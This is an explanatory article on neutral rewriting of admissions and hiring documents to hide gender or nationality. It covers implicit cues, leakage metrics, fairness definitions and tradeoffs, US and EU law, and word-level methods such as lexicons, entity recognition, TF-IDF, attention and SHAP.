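# Rewriting text to hide a person's gender or nationality while keeping what a decision needs

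## What it means to hide gender or nationality in a text

Neutral rewriting means altering a text so that a reader can no longer tell some fact about the person it describes, such as gender or nationality, while the other information in it survives. Researchers study it mainly on documents that feed into selection decisions: recommendation letters, résumés and application essays. The following invented sentence could come from a letter for a doctoral applicant:

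> She is a delightful colleague, and in her first term she found the error that had spoiled two years of our measurements.

The pronouns directly reveal the applicant's gender. The word "delightful" only suggests it, because letter writers use it more often to describe women. An admissions committee needs the information in the rest of the sentence.

A good rewrite might be: "The applicant works well with others and in the first term found the error that had spoiled two years of our measurements." This removes the pronouns and the adjective but keeps the discovery. It also loses a little of the writer's warmth, and praise for working well with others may itself suggest one gender.

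A minimal rewrite changes only the pronouns: "They are a delightful colleague, and in their first term they found the error that had spoiled two years of our measurements." It is faithful to the original, but anyone who associates "delightful" with women still has a clue to the colleague's gender.

An example of a destructive rewrite is "The applicant is a good colleague who did useful work in the first term." It hides the applicant's gender but also removes any reason to admit them. Damage can also be harder to spot. A rewrite saying that the applicant "helped to correct two years of our measurements" is fluent and neutral, but it describes the applicant's discovery as mere assistance.

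### Explicit and implicit cues

The protected attribute is the fact that a rewrite should hide. The outcome signal is the content that bears legitimately on the decision, such as evidence of research ability. An explicit cue is a word that states the protected attribute outright, such as "she", "Mr", "father" or the name of a country. Some explicit cues are part of an achievement. *Detect and Perturb* (He, Majumder and McAuley, 2021), a study of rewriting graduate admissions letters, mentions the "Chinese Mathematical Olympiad", where "Chinese" points to nationality and "Mathematical Olympiad" is evidence of ability.

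An implicit cue only correlates with the attribute, and it may be a single word. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) examines letters for a US medical residency programme. It lists "delightful", "wonderful" and "humanitarian" among the words that point to a woman, and "humble", "respectful" and "combat" among those that point to a man. Some of these words fit a pattern that social scientists described long before. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) summarises their finding that letter writers more often describe women with communal adjectives, which concern warmth and helping others, and men with agentic ones, which concern leading and taking initiative.

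Topics can be cues too. In *AI and Holistic Review*, Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues (2020) found that "softball" and "ballet" were far more common in women's college application essays, and "baseball" and "chess" in men's. Their list of women's words also contains "daughter" and "Latina", which are explicit cues. For nationality, He and colleagues point to "extracurricular", because both the word and the subject appear more in letters for American students than in letters for Chinese students. Style can also be a cue. In the Chinese-language résumés studied in *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations*, men's résumés were longer, while women's had longer sentences and a more varied vocabulary.

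Whether a word is an implicit cue depends on its context and on the collection of texts. As He and colleagues observe, "beautiful person" may suggest a woman, while "beautiful work" suggests neither gender. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* found no significant overall difference between men and women in the language features it measured in 431 neurology residency letters. A list of adjectives that suggest gender in one programme's letters may therefore be of little use for another's.

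### The task

The task is to rewrite a text so that it hides the protected attribute but keeps the information the decision needs. He et al. add that the edits should be as small as possible and the result fluent. *AgentStealth* (2025), a study of anonymising what people post online, frames the same aim as a contest between two models. One rewrites the text *t* into a new text *t̃*, and the other, the attacker, tries to infer the attribute from *t̃*. The rewriter should make the attacker fail while keeping *t̃* useful, and a weight, λ, sets how much usefulness the rewriter may give up for better hiding.

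*AgentStealth* measures a rewrite's usefulness by its similarity to the original text, partly by counting the word sequences they share. For a recommendation letter, this is only a rough measure of whether the rewrite keeps the information a decision needs. Changing "found the error" to "helped to correct" alters few words but considerably weakens the applicant's case. Hiding gender can also conflict with keeping that information, since having been president of a sorority is evidence of leadership but also reveals the applicant's gender.

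The task is unusual because there are no examples to learn from. Builders of a translation system can train it on millions of sentences paired with good translations. Nobody has a corpus of recommendation letters paired with "neutral" versions, and it is not obvious who could write one, since writers do not notice the implicit cues they use. Researchers do have labels. An admissions office knows each applicant's gender and nationality and whether it admitted them, and He and colleagues use letters with those records attached. Builders therefore have to train a rewriter indirectly. They can measure whether a text still reveals gender, or whether it still predicts admission, without having an ideal rewrite to compare it with.

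### Who would use it, and what else they could do

Admissions offices already put software between the applicant and the reader. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, describes an AI essay reader at Virginia Tech that scores each short essay alongside one human reader. A second person steps in if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Stony Brook University was testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters. A neutral rewriter could also run before anyone opens the file, but its purpose would partly conflict with that of the summaries. Stony Brook wants the summaries to highlight circumstances such as caring for siblings at home, and family details can be implicit cues to gender or nationality.

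A letter writer could run the tool on a draft. *Decoding the Reference Letter* describes a workshop that teaches writers in academic medicine to spot gendered adjectives in their letters, and the tool would do part of this automatically. The writer is also best placed to notice a change in meaning, such as "found" becoming "helped to correct". He et al. prefer this use, or use by a neutral third party who checks the output, to running the system as a black box.

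Some drafts are now written by a chatbot, which may add its own cues. In 2023, Wan and colleagues asked ChatGPT for letters about two invented students, and it described Kelly as a "well-liked member" of the community and Joseph as a "natural leader". A more recent study, *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation for Applicants*, found no significant difference in agentic or communal words between letters for women and men, though the letters for women contained more personal pronouns.

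The third likely user is someone building a model to screen applications. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model that scores résumés can learn bias. If the people who scored past résumés marked women down, a model trained on those scores can learn to do the same, provided it can infer gender from the applicants' biographies. Hiding gender in the biographies would remove the information the model needs to apply that penalty.

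All three could leave the text alone and change the reader instead. An office can train its staff. A model's owner has further options, which *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) divides into two approaches. The owner can instruct the model not to use demographic information, or alter its internal calculations so that it can no longer represent race or gender as it reads. Either way, the letter stays as its author wrote it, so no evidence of merit is lost. Editing a model's internals can also deal with cues that ordinary anonymisation leaves in place, such as the name of a historically Black college on a résumé.

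Correcting bias in one reader leaves other readers unchanged. Editing a model's internals requires access that customers of a commercial model usually lack, and it doesn't affect the committee member who reads the same letter afterwards. A correction that suits one model may also be wrong for its successor. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of fourteen language models as résumé screeners, found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. Rewriting the text doesn't require knowing which way a reader is biased, but the attribute must be hidden successfully, which is usually tested by having a machine try to guess it.

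### Measuring what a text gives away

A classifier is a program that sorts items, here texts, into classes. Its builder gives it many examples with the right answers, such as letters marked with each applicant's gender. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the examples, and the builder then tests it on letters not used in training. For each text, it returns a probability for every class, such as 0.7 for female and 0.3 for male, and a cutoff, usually 0.5, turns the probability into an answer. An attribute classifier predicts the protected attribute, while an outcome classifier predicts the decision, such as whether the programme admitted the applicant. Leakage is how well a classifier can still predict the attribute from the rewritten text.

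Accuracy, the share of right answers, is the simplest measure, but it is misleading unless one knows the base rate, which is the accuracy of always naming the most common class. Of the 8,992 residency letters that Alexander and colleagues collected, 6,205 were for men, so a program that always answered "male" would be right 69% of the time. In the essays that Alvero and colleagues studied, the base rate for gender was 58%. An accuracy of 65% would therefore be better than the base rate for the essays but worse than the base rate for the letters.

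The AUC avoids this difficulty. It is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose a classifier gives two letters about women "female" scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three letters about men scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.5, it gets three of the five right, or 60%, the same as if it had answered "male" every time. But the letter about a woman scores higher in five of the six possible pairings with a letter about a man, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The letters reveal a lot about gender, but accuracy at that cutoff doesn't show it. The AUC does not depend on the cutoff, as Google notes in its guide for developers.

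The base rate also complicates the word "neutral". He and colleagues aim for a text from which a classifier gives every class the same probability, so 50% female and 50% male. But if a reader knows that 69% of the applicants are men, a letter that reveals nothing about gender should leave their estimate at 69% male. To lower that estimate to 50%, the letter would need wording about 2.2 times as likely in a letter for a woman as in one for a man (0.69 divided by 0.31), which is a mild cue that the applicant is a woman. The two ideas of neutrality agree when the groups are equal in size, or when the classifier's builder has balanced them in training.

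### How a machine reads and writes a sentence

Neural networks calculate with numbers, so they first turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning or use close together. The smaller version of BERT, a network that many of these studies use, produces lists of 768 numbers. Information about gender can be spread across many of these numbers rather than stored in a single one, so a text with every pronoun removed may still have a "female" embedding.

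An encoder is the part of a network that reads a text and produces embeddings. A decoder writes text, one word at a time. A network with both suits rewriting well, since the encoder reads the original sentence and the decoder writes the new one. Most chatbots have only a decoder, which treats the user's request as the beginning of a text and continues it.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every word that could come next, given the words so far. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which may be pieces of words.) After "The applicant is a", it might give "talented" 0.30, "careful" 0.15 and "delightful" 0.10, with thousands of other words sharing the rest. The software picks either the most likely word or a random one drawn in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next word. When the model is rewriting a letter, the probabilities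 also depend on the original letter. Nothing in this procedure favours neutral wording, and a model that has learned from real letters will tend to give "delightful" a higher probability after "She is a" than after "He is a".

### The families of methods

Redaction deletes cues or replaces them with neutral forms, as when "She" becomes "The applicant". Adversarial removal trains a rewriter against a classifier that predicts the attribute, and some versions also translate the text into another language and back to remove the original phrasing. Decoding-time steering adjusts a model's word probabilities as it generates text, without retraining it, so that "delightful" becomes less likely and a less revealing word more likely. An instructed language model rewrites the text according to a user's plain-language description. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), for example,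 instructs the model to suppress, generalise or keep each passage according to its relevance to what the writer meant to communicate. A counterfactual version changes the person's group ("He is a delightful colleague, and in his first term he found the error..."). This hides nothing by itself, but it lets a tester check whether a reader treats the two applicants differently.

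## Deciding what to remove and what to keep

Anyone building a rewriter first has to decide what it should achieve, because "hiding gender" can mean different things. It may mean that the output would be the same if the letter had been about a man (invariance), or that nobody could infer the applicant's gender from the output (independence). An admissions office may also care more about relevance than gender, and want only the information that bears on an agreed list of criteria. A rewriter can achieve any one of these goals and fail at the others.

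### Invariance, independence and listed criteria

The definition of invariance uses counterfactual versions. Let *x* be a text and *g* a group, and let T(*x*, *g*) be the text *x* altered to present its subject as a member of *g*. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, use this notation to state what a redaction, ρ, must do:

ρ(T(*x*, *g*)) = ρ(*x*) for every group *g*

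The rewriter must produce the same output from the female version, the male version and the original. Replacing "she" and "he" with "the applicant" does this. A reader who sees only that output cannot favour either version, however prejudiced they are.

That guarantee covers only the changes that T makes. In the letter about the delightful colleague, "delightful" appears in both the female and the male version, so ρ can leave that cue in place. After Isley and colleagues redacted a set of master's applications in this way, a classifier could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.81. If T also swapped "delightful" for an adjective more common in letters about men, ρ would have to remove both adjectives. The formula doesn't define which parts of a text count as gender, so whoever specifies T has to decide.

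Independence is a stronger demand. The rewritten text must carry no information about the group, so that a reader's best estimate of the chance that the applicant is a woman is simply the share of women among all applicants:

Pr(*g* | ρ(*x*)) = Pr(*g*)

A requirement that letters not reveal gender covers "delightful", ballet, sentence length and patterns nobody has noticed yet. It also applies to a collection of letters as a whole, and a rewriter can meet it in perverse ways. Suppose "warm" appears in 40% of letters for women and 20% of letters for men. A rewriter that knew each applicant's gender could add "warm" to a quarter of the men's letters that lacked it, bringing the men's share to 40% too. The word would no longer reveal gender, but a fifth of the men's letters would contain praise that their writers never gave.

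A blank page satisfies both formulas, and neither tells a designer which information is worth keeping.

One way to decide what to keep is to list the criteria for the decision. Graduate admission, for example, should depend on academic performance or research potential, according to He and colleagues. Isley and colleagues worked with the staff of a master's programme in public policy to write a far more detailed list of 396 measures. Of these, 39 concern recommendation letters, such as how strongly the writer endorses the applicant and which technical skills the letter mentions. Their system uses the list to score applications, but a rewriter could use such a list to keep what bears on a criterion and remove the rest. It would remove "delightful" because the word is irrelevant to the decision, whether or not it suggests a woman. It would keep "found the error" even if such phrases turned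 out to be more common in letters for men, so gender might still be predictable from the rewritten letter. Writing the list takes time and expertise, and the rewrite will remove any kind of merit that the list's writers did not foresee.

### What independence costs

If a committee decides from the rewritten text alone, and that text is independent of gender, the decision must be independent of gender too, because the committee has no other information about the applicant. Each group's share of the admitted applicants will therefore equal its share of all applicants, apart from chance variation. In a pool that is 31% female, about 31% of those admitted would be women, however strong or weak the women's applications were.

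This holds only if the committee sees only the rewritten text. If it also reads transcripts and test scores, admission rates can still differ between the groups. A rewrite that only partly achieves independence will bring the rates closer but not make them equal.

Equal rates harm some applicants unless the groups are equally qualified, and those harmed may belong to the group that the rewriter's owner hoped to protect. Isley and colleagues point out that forcing equal rates penalises women when women are on average the better applicants.

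Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how large the cost must be. Their theorem concerns any yes-or-no prediction that is independent of the group. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the shares of the two groups that the programme actually admitted, and let Err₀ and Err₁ be the shares of each group for which the prediction is wrong. Then:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |*p*₀ − *p*₁|

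The proof starts from independence, which means that the prediction admits the same share, *r*, of both groups. If the programme admitted 30% of a group and the prediction admits 25%, the prediction must be wrong about at least 5% of that group, since each wrong prediction changes the number admitted by only one. So Err₀ is at least the distance from *p*₀ to *r*, and Err₁ is at least the distance from *r* to *p*₁. Those two distances add up to at least the distance from *p*₀ to *p*₁, so Err₀ + Err₁ is at least that distance too.

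Suppose a programme had 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and admitted 300 from group A (30%) and 200 from group B (20%). If a prediction admits both groups at the same rate, its error rates for the two groups must sum to at least 10 percentage points. A prediction that admits 25% of each group wrongly rejects at least 50 applicants from A and wrongly admits at least 50 from B, which is 5% of each group. A prediction that admits 30% of each can be right about everyone in A, but it wrongly admits at least 100 applicants from B. Because the groups are the same size, the average error is at least 5% whichever rate is chosen.

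Zhao and Gordon note that a low overall error can hide a large error for a minority. If B supplies a tenth of the applicants, for example, admitting 30% of each group could give an overall error of 1%, although the prediction is wrong about 10% of B. Zhao and Gordon also show that no general theorem could set a higher minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates. If a programme admitted everyone in one group and nobody in the other, a prediction that everybody is admitted would be wrong about all of one group and none of the other, and the sum would be exactly 100 points.

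An imperfect rewrite lowers the minimum total error but doesn't eliminate it. If the predicted admission rates still differ by 4 points, the errors must, by the same reasoning, sum to at least 6 points instead of 10.

However, the theorem is easy to overuse. It compares an independent prediction with a perfect one, and nobody can predict admission perfectly from a letter. A classifier that misclassifies a third of each group has error rates that sum to about 67 points, far above the minimum of 10, so the theorem alone gives no reason to expect that a rewrite would make it worse. The theorem also doesn't apply to invariance or to listed criteria as such, because both allow the groups' admission rates to differ. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses another standard, accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups. The theorem doesn't apply to accuracy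 parity either, because a perfect predictor meets that standard even when the groups' admission rates differ.

### When the recorded decisions are biased

All these errors are disagreements with the programme's decisions, which may themselves have been wrong. The programme admitted 300 people from A and 200 from B. If unprejudiced readers would have admitted 250 from each, a prediction that picked out exactly those 500 people would disagree with the records at least 50 times in each group. Its measured error would be at least 10 points in total, the theorem's minimum, even though it made no mistakes about merit.

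Intermediate cases are more likely. If fair rates would have been 28% and 22%, the true gap is 6 points. An independent prediction must then make errors in judging merit that sum to at least 6 points, and the other 4 points of the apparent 10-point minimum come from bias in the records. When Isley and colleagues added an artificial bias against women to real admissions scores, the models that best predicted the biased scores were not the ones that best predicted the original scores.

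The records alone don't show how much of the gap comes from merit and how much from bias. Later success would be better evidence, but an institution observes it only for the people it accepted. Sending readers altered copies of the same application can reveal whether they respond to gender, but not how qualified the applicants in each group are. If a rewrite lowers accuracy at predicting admission, the drop is therefore an upper limit on the harm done, which may be zero.

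Biased records can also undermine a good list of criteria. Suppose public service is on the list and women do more of it. A model trained on decisions that were unfair to women may learn to give public service too little weight. It would then penalise women through a criterion everyone accepts, even if it had no information about gender.

### Hard cases

Some phrases reveal a person's gender or nationality while describing an achievement that can be stated without it. For example, a physics degree from a women's college almost always means that the applicant is a woman. A rewriter can replace the college's name with "a small liberal arts college" and keep the degree, courses and grades. The committee can then no longer use what it knows about the college's standards, so the rewriter should include some evidence of them, such as that its physics graduates regularly go on to doctoral programmes.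 The rewriter must also replace the name everywhere else in the file, including the transcript.

"President of his fraternity" can become "president of a student society with 80 members". Alexander and colleagues put "fraternity" and "sorority" on their list of words to neutralise. Isley and colleagues, who were making altered copies, instead told a language model to find a plausible counterpart, such as the Girl Scout Gold Award for an Eagle Scout. Their instructions also give the example of "her pregnancy", which has no clean counterpart. If a letter mentions a pregnancy to explain a year's gap, "a year's leave" keeps what the committee needs.

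Military service is more difficult because the decision may depend on the same experience that reveals gender or nationality. In a country that conscripts only men, an applicant who spent two years in the army is almost certainly a man, and the service may also suggest his nationality. Writing "led a team of thirty for two years" instead preserves the responsibility. But for an applicant to a residency in anaesthesiology, treating casualties in combat is clinical experience, and leaving out the combat would understate it. A rewriter following a list of criteria would keep the combat even though it hints at gender, whereas one trying to make the text independent of gender and nationality would have to remove it.

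The word "leadership" raises the same problem in a milder form. Alexander and colleagues deleted single words from letters and counted how often a classifier changed its guess about the applicant's gender. Deleting "leadership" changed the guess from male to female about nine times and from female to male three times. For "research" the counts were about 25 and 14. These counts are small, and nine of the ten words they list, including "year" and "number", changed the guess from male to female more often than the reverse, so some of the difference may reflect the classifier's tendencies more than the words. Even if "research" does lean male, removing it from an application to a research programme would be absurd. It is better to make the claim specific. "Organised the weekly seminar for two years" gives a committee more information than "showed leadership", and the same words can describe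 anyone who did it.

Foreign grading scales have to be converted. In Germany 1.0 is the best grade, so an applicant with a 1.3 is excellent, but an American reader who sees "1.3" without the country will assume a 4-point scale and think the student is failing. Deleting only the country is therefore worse than leaving the text alone. "In the top 5% of the class" hides the country and keeps the meaning, provided that someone knows how the class performed. If nobody does, the choice is between keeping a cue to nationality and guessing the applicant's ability.

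A language test also reveals something about nationality, since programmes usually ask for one only from applicants educated in another language. If the programme needs only a minimum level, the office can check the scores itself and write "meets the language requirement" in the file of every applicant who does, including native speakers. This hides the difference between an adequate score and an outstanding one, which may not matter for an engineering degree but would for a translation degree.

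An essay about migration is the hardest of these cases because the experience is its subject, so removing the attribute leaves no separate achievement to preserve. "I left Aleppo at fifteen and finished school in a language I was still learning" could become "I changed schools at fifteen and adapted to a new environment". The rewrite hides the nationality, but it could describe almost anyone who changed schools at that age.

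### Protection or erasure

The argument for removing such content is that applicants can't choose their readers. Someone who mentions a women's engineering society can't know whether the reader will admire it, ignore it or hold it against her. Isley and colleagues describe the best-known experiment on this kind of bias, in which employers received applications that were identical except for the name. Those with names suggesting a Black applicant drew significantly fewer callbacks. If the reader never learns the attribute, the applicant doesn't have to rely on the reader's good will. Removal also spares applicants from deciding how much about themselves is safe to reveal.

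Opponents can reply that an applicant's circumstances are often part of the evidence. A B in chemistry means something different when the student earned it six months after arriving in the country. A reader who sees only the B will treat that student like a native speaker with the same grade, and will underestimate the newcomer. He and colleagues concede in their discussion of ethics that removing bias may also remove some meaningful signal. Opponents can also object on grounds of authorship, since an applicant who chose to write about her migration may not want software to turn it into a change of schools, even if the edit improves her chances.

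A compromise is to describe the circumstance in general terms, such as "while still learning the language of instruction", which keeps the difficulty and hides the country. Readers can still infer that the applicant probably migrated, so the text would fail a test of independence, but an office that lists "progress in difficult circumstances" among its criteria could accept it. The compromise will not suit an office that wants to consider group membership deliberately, for example to redress past exclusion. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that group-neutral methods can rule out such policies.

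The case for removing a cue depends largely on who put it there. Applicants don't choose a word like "delightful" in a recommendation letter, usually never see it, and lose little if the office removes it, so the case for removing such incidental wording is strong. The case is weak for what applicants choose to tell about themselves, such as the subject of an essay, and the office could at least ask them before removing it.

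### The law

US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment (treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic) from disparate impact (applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without adequate justification). Invariance mainly addresses disparate treatment, since readers can't act on an attribute they can't see. Independence comes closer to addressing disparate impact, because it removes the difference in selection rates. But Isley and colleagues warn that enforcing equal rates might be illegal gender or racial "balancing". The law here is unsettled. The Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), while two federal appeals courts upheld race-neutral school admissions policies that had changed the racial make-up of the intake. The *Harvard* decision also lets universities consider applicants' accounts of how race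 affected their lives, so it gives universities no reason to remove those accounts from essays.

The federal government has recently turned against disparate-impact claims, which in employment arise under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Traditionally, a worker had to show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity, according to Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026). The employer could answer that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the worker then had to show that a less discriminatory alternative existed. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. In the department's view, only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination should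 create liability. A proposal to rescind the guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

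Workers can still sue over disparate impact, whatever position the agencies take, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In education, the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals could not bring disparate-impact claims under the rules on race and national origin. That left enforcement largely to the department that has now abandoned it. For a US admissions office, the more pressing legal risk is now intentional unequal treatment, including a rewriter tuned to produce a particular balance of groups.

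Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, AI systems that determine admission to education are high-risk, as are systems for recruitment. The recruitment category includes systems "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. High-risk status brings duties such as documentation, human oversight and checks for bias. These duties do not apply yet. Legislators postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for admissions and hiring systems.

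It is unclear whether a neutral rewriter would count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance exempts tools that only prepare files for human assessment, such as those that process text or translate application documents. It doesn't mention tools that hide identity. A rewriter resembles a translator in some ways, but one that changes "found the error" to "helped to correct" could alter the decision, and the exemption doesn't cover tools with that kind of influence. It also doesn't cover systems that profile people, and a rewriter that first predicts each applicant's gender or nationality might count as one. The position is clearer for candidates who use a rewriter on their own CVs, because the Commission places CV-tailoring tools that candidates control outside the high-risk category for recruitment.

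Testing a rewriter raises another legal question, because the tester needs to know the attribute the rewriter is supposed to hide. The 2026 amendment lets more organisations process specially protected data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards. Gender is not specially protected, so ordinary data protection rules apply to an office that records it for testing.

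## Finding and replacing the words that give the attribute away

The simplest way to hide gender or nationality is to edit the text word by word. An office removes names and other identifiers, replaces the terms on a list of gendered or national words, uses statistics to find implicit cues, and then deletes, masks or substitutes them. Explicit cues are fairly easy to remove this way, but implicit cues are much harder because there are thousands of them and many also carry information about merit.

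### Names and identifiers

An admissions office knows each applicant's name, so a program can search the file for that name, as well as for email addresses and links to personal pages. Letters also contain nicknames, misspelled names and the names of supervisors or spouses, which the office may not have on record. Developers find these with named entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text marks the words that name people, places and organisations.

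These models miss names from some groups more often than from others. Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, inserted names typical of different groups into 100 hospital discharge notes and tested nine tools on them. The best tool found 97% of the names, while spaCy, a widely used language library, found 63%. The tools most often missed names that have other meanings, such as "An" and "Cleveland". On average, they found rare names associated with white Americans more often than more common names associated with Asian Americans. *Behind the Mask* (2022) reports a wider gap for Google's service, which in one of four datasets missed 51% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 19% of white names. A tool with this fault works least well for the applicants whose names reveal their nationality. When Xiao and colleagues retrained spaCy on clinical notes filled with diverse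 names, the share it found rose from 62% to 95%.

Nationality can also appear in the name of something else, such as a competition. The recognition model used by He and colleagues missed "Chinese Mathematical Olympiad", so they added a rule that deletes every country, city and nationality on a list. With "Chinese" deleted, a reader can't tell whether the competition was national or local.

The placeholder that replaces a name can itself become a cue. Alexander and colleagues used a few fixed placeholders, including "identifier", and that word then appeared among the nouns associated with women, perhaps because writers used names more often in letters about women. Changing the placeholder to "the applicant" would not help, since a classifier can count that phrase just as easily.

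### Lists of gendered and national terms

A lexicon is a list of explicit cues, usually with a replacement for each. He and colleagues used one that replaces "he" and "she" with "they", "girl" with "person" and "freshman" with "first-year student", and deletes "Mr" and "Ms". Alexander and colleagues merged two published lists and added search patterns to catch variants such as "she's".

A list of gendered words can easily miss some. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, used a list of 29 words that included "her", "him" and "waitress" but omitted "his", "actress", "mom" and "brother". After they removed the listed words, all four of the omitted ones ranked among the twenty strongest cues to a man or to a woman, so some of the remaining leakage came from ordinary gendered words that a longer list would have caught. The list also included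 "fraternity" and "sorority" but not the Greek letters in those societies' names, so "psi" and "tau" still pointed to men and "omega" and "zeta" to women.

Replacing pronouns also breaks the grammar. The rules of He and colleagues produced "they is not a keen lover of basketball". Sun, Webster and colleagues explain in *They, Them, Theirs* (2021) why simple find-and-replace can't avoid such errors. "Her" must become "their" in "this is her pen" but "them" in "this pen belongs to her", and a verb must change only if its subject was "he" or "she". Their program parses each sentence to find those verbs. When a pronoun has several possible replacements, the program writes out every version and keeps the one with the highest probability under GPT-2, a language model. On 500 test sentences, the program's word error rate was 0.63%, measured against versions written by people, compared with 12.4%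 for the unedited sentences. *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) describes a simpler repair, running a grammar checker after the replacement.

Even rare errors can reveal gender. "Them research" can only come from "her research", because "his" never becomes "them". Sun and colleagues found that their program made more mistakes in sentences about women, partly because "her" can become either "them" or "their". A classifier could learn to detect those mistakes.

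Sun and colleagues also excluded sentences that mention more than one person, whereas a recommendation letter involves at least a writer and an applicant. Replacing both pronouns in the invented sentence "Professor Ruiz said that she had never seen her lose patience" gives "Professor Ruiz said that they had never seen them lose patience", and the reader has to work out who "they" and "them" are. A better program would change only the pronouns that refer to the applicant, but it would first have to identify those pronouns correctly.

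Nouns for other people cause similar trouble. Even without "her", the "husband" in "her husband" strongly suggests the applicant's gender, while "the mother of one of her patients" reveals nothing about it once "her" is removed. A lexicon treats "husband" and "mother" alike. He et al. give an example from book reviews, where the attribute to hide was the book's genre. Their rules replaced "children" with "readers", which turned a remark about children coping with a new sibling into one about readers doing so.

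Alexander and colleagues avoided the grammatical problems by replacing every male term with its female counterpart, so that every applicant became "she". The sentences stay fluent, and the pronouns no longer distinguish men from women. This method suits an experiment with classifiers better than a real admissions office, where readers would have to remember that "she" doesn't indicate an applicant's gender. It can also make a letter false, for example by saying that a man rowed on the women's team.

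### Finding the cues that no list contains

Researchers use three main techniques to find implicit cues: TF-IDF scores, attention scores and SHAP values.

TF-IDF stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It gives a word a high score if the word is frequent in one text and rare in the rest of the collection. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, use this version:

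score = tf × (log(N / df) + 1)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts, and df is the number that contain the word. Suppose "delightful" occurs twice in one letter and appears in 20 of the 1,000 letters in a collection. Its score in that letter is 2 × (log 50 + 1), or about 9.8. If "patient" occurs ten times in the same letter but appears in all 1,000, its score is only slightly higher, at 10 × (log 1 + 1), or 10.

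The formula doesn't take gender into account, so researchers find cues by giving the scores to a simple classifier such as logistic regression. The classifier learns a positive or negative weight for each word, adds up the weighted scores and converts the total into a probability. The words with the largest weights are the suspected cues.

Leininger and colleagues tested this method on German résumés written by small language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote 1,200 résumés by combining 30 anonymised job-seeker profiles with 40 names, so only the name differed between versions of the same profile. The researchers then deleted the names and merged gendered job titles, so that "Kaufmann" (salesman) and "Kauffrau" (saleswoman) both became "Kauf-mann/-frau". A classifier could still tell the men's résumés from the women's, with an AUC of 0.90 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 0.92 for Google's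 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest cue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more often for women, while GPT-4o-mini used "Fachmann" more often for men. The rules had merged "Fachmann" with "Fachfrau" but left "Fachkraft" separate, so the choice between synonyms still revealed gender. Adding "Fachkraft" to the merged group would remove that cue, but Gemini also used "Profi" (pro) more often for men. Once the names were deleted, résumés written for Turkish names were almost impossible to tell from those written for German names. Résumés that people write themselves may reveal more or less than these.

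Attention weights come from inside a classifier such as BERT, which updates each word's embedding by mixing in information from the other words. The weights sum to 1 and set each word's share in the mixture. BERT adds an extra token to the start of the text, and the classifier bases its answer on that token's final embedding. He and colleagues take the weights that link this token to each word in the last layer, treat the words with the highest weights as the cues, and mask a fixed percentage of each sentence. They tried 10%, 20% and 30% and found that the choice made little difference to their results. A fixed percentage is crude, because at 20% a ten-word sentence loses two words, perhaps "found" and "error", even if it contains no cue.

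Researchers also disagree about whether attention identifies the words that matter. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often failed to correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) concluded that attention gives some indication of importance, but a noisy and unreliable one. BERT has many sets of attention weights, and averaging them works poorly. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) got much better results by learning how much to rely on each set from tests that deleted words and measured the effect. Attention can therefore be a first filter that takes little compute, but deleting a word and running the classifier again is a more direct check.

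SHAP values extend that idea of deletion. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced them as a way to divide a single prediction among the features that produced it, which here are words. The value of word *i* in a text of *n* words is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with *i*) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and f(S) is the classifier's output when it sees only the words in S. The difference in the second bracket is how much the output changes when word *i* is added to S. The fraction weights each set so that the result equals the average change from adding word *i* when the words are added one at a time in random order.

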